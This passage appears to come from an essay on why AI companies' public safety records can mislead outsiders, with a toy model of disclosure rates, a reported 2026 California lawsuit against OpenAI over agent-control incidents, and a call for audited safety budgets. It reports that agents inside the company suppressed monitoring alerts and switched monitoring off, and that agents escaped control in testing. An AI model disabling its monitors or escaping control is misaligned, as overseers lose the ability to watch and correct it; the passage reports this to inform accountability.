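The public pledge attracted attention, but outsiders could not tell whether the company was keeping it until former insiders spoke up. This resembles the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described. However, there is no sign that the processors went to more visible safety measures instead. Leike blamed the focus on products, and production had also come before safety at the Davis-Besse reactor.

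### Why the public record can mislead

A company's publications usually mention most of its visible work but only some of its hidden work. If v is the effort that goes into visible work, h the effort that goes into hidden work and q the share of hidden work that the company discloses, then

visible share of the record = v / (v + qh)

Two invented companies show how badly this can mislead:

| | Company A | Company B |
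|---|---|---|
| Visible work | 30 | 80 |
| Hidden work | 70 | 20 |
| Share of hidden work disclosed | 5% | 50% |
| Visible share of all safety work | 30% | 80% |
| Visible share of the public record | 90% | 89% |

Company A puts most of its effort into hidden work and Company B puts most into visible work, yet their records look almost identical, so an outsider who doesn't know q cannot tell them apart. Changes in a company's record over time are more informative, but only if q stays the same. SB 53 probably raised q by forcing companies to disclose more.

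Company disclosures can also leave out failures. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents. On those figures, OpenAI had disclosed about a third of them at most.

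The complaint also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give investigators details of all the incidents. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and was cooperating with the attorney general, and that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem every major AI developer had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The complaint's claims are allegations in a pending case, and the undisclosed incidents may have been minor, but outsiders cannot judge that without the details.

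OpenAI has disclosed some embarrassing failures. According to Boone, it reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. This matters for judging hidden measures, because a company can spend heavily on monitoring that its models can disable.

### The figures that would settle it

Companies could answer much of the question by publishing their internal budgets. None of the leading developers regularly publishes a full breakdown of its safety work, but a few have released fragments:

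| Figure | What it would show | What companies have released |
|---|---|---|
| Staff on each kind of safety work, before and after a public scare | Whether fear moves people from hidden to visible work | Anthropic said in November 2026 that it was moving more than 100 people to safety and security, but gave no full breakdown |
| Computing power for safety research, monitoring and filters | Whether hidden work gets scarce processors | OpenAI's estimate for internal monitoring and Anthropic's for its filters, each as a share of the work covered |
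| Spending on security, product safeguards and publicity | How much visible and hidden work cost | No comparable figures |
| Safety requests that managers refused or postponed | What the company left undone | Almost nothing, apart from accounts by former staff |
| All serious incidents, including those found internally | Whether the measures work | Selected cases, with no agreed definition |

An independent auditor would have to apply the same definition of safety work to every company's figures. Training a model to follow instructions prevents accidents and also makes the model easier to sell, so a company could label almost any improvement as safety. The auditor would also need records from before and after a scare, because a single year's budget could show how a company divides its effort but not whether fear had changed the division.

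The chemical industry offers an encouraging precedent, because compulsory emissions reports let economists compare members of Responsible Care with other companies. California's SB 53 does not require similar reports on safety staff, spending or computing power. From January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, but the report will combine the companies' figures and leave out their names.
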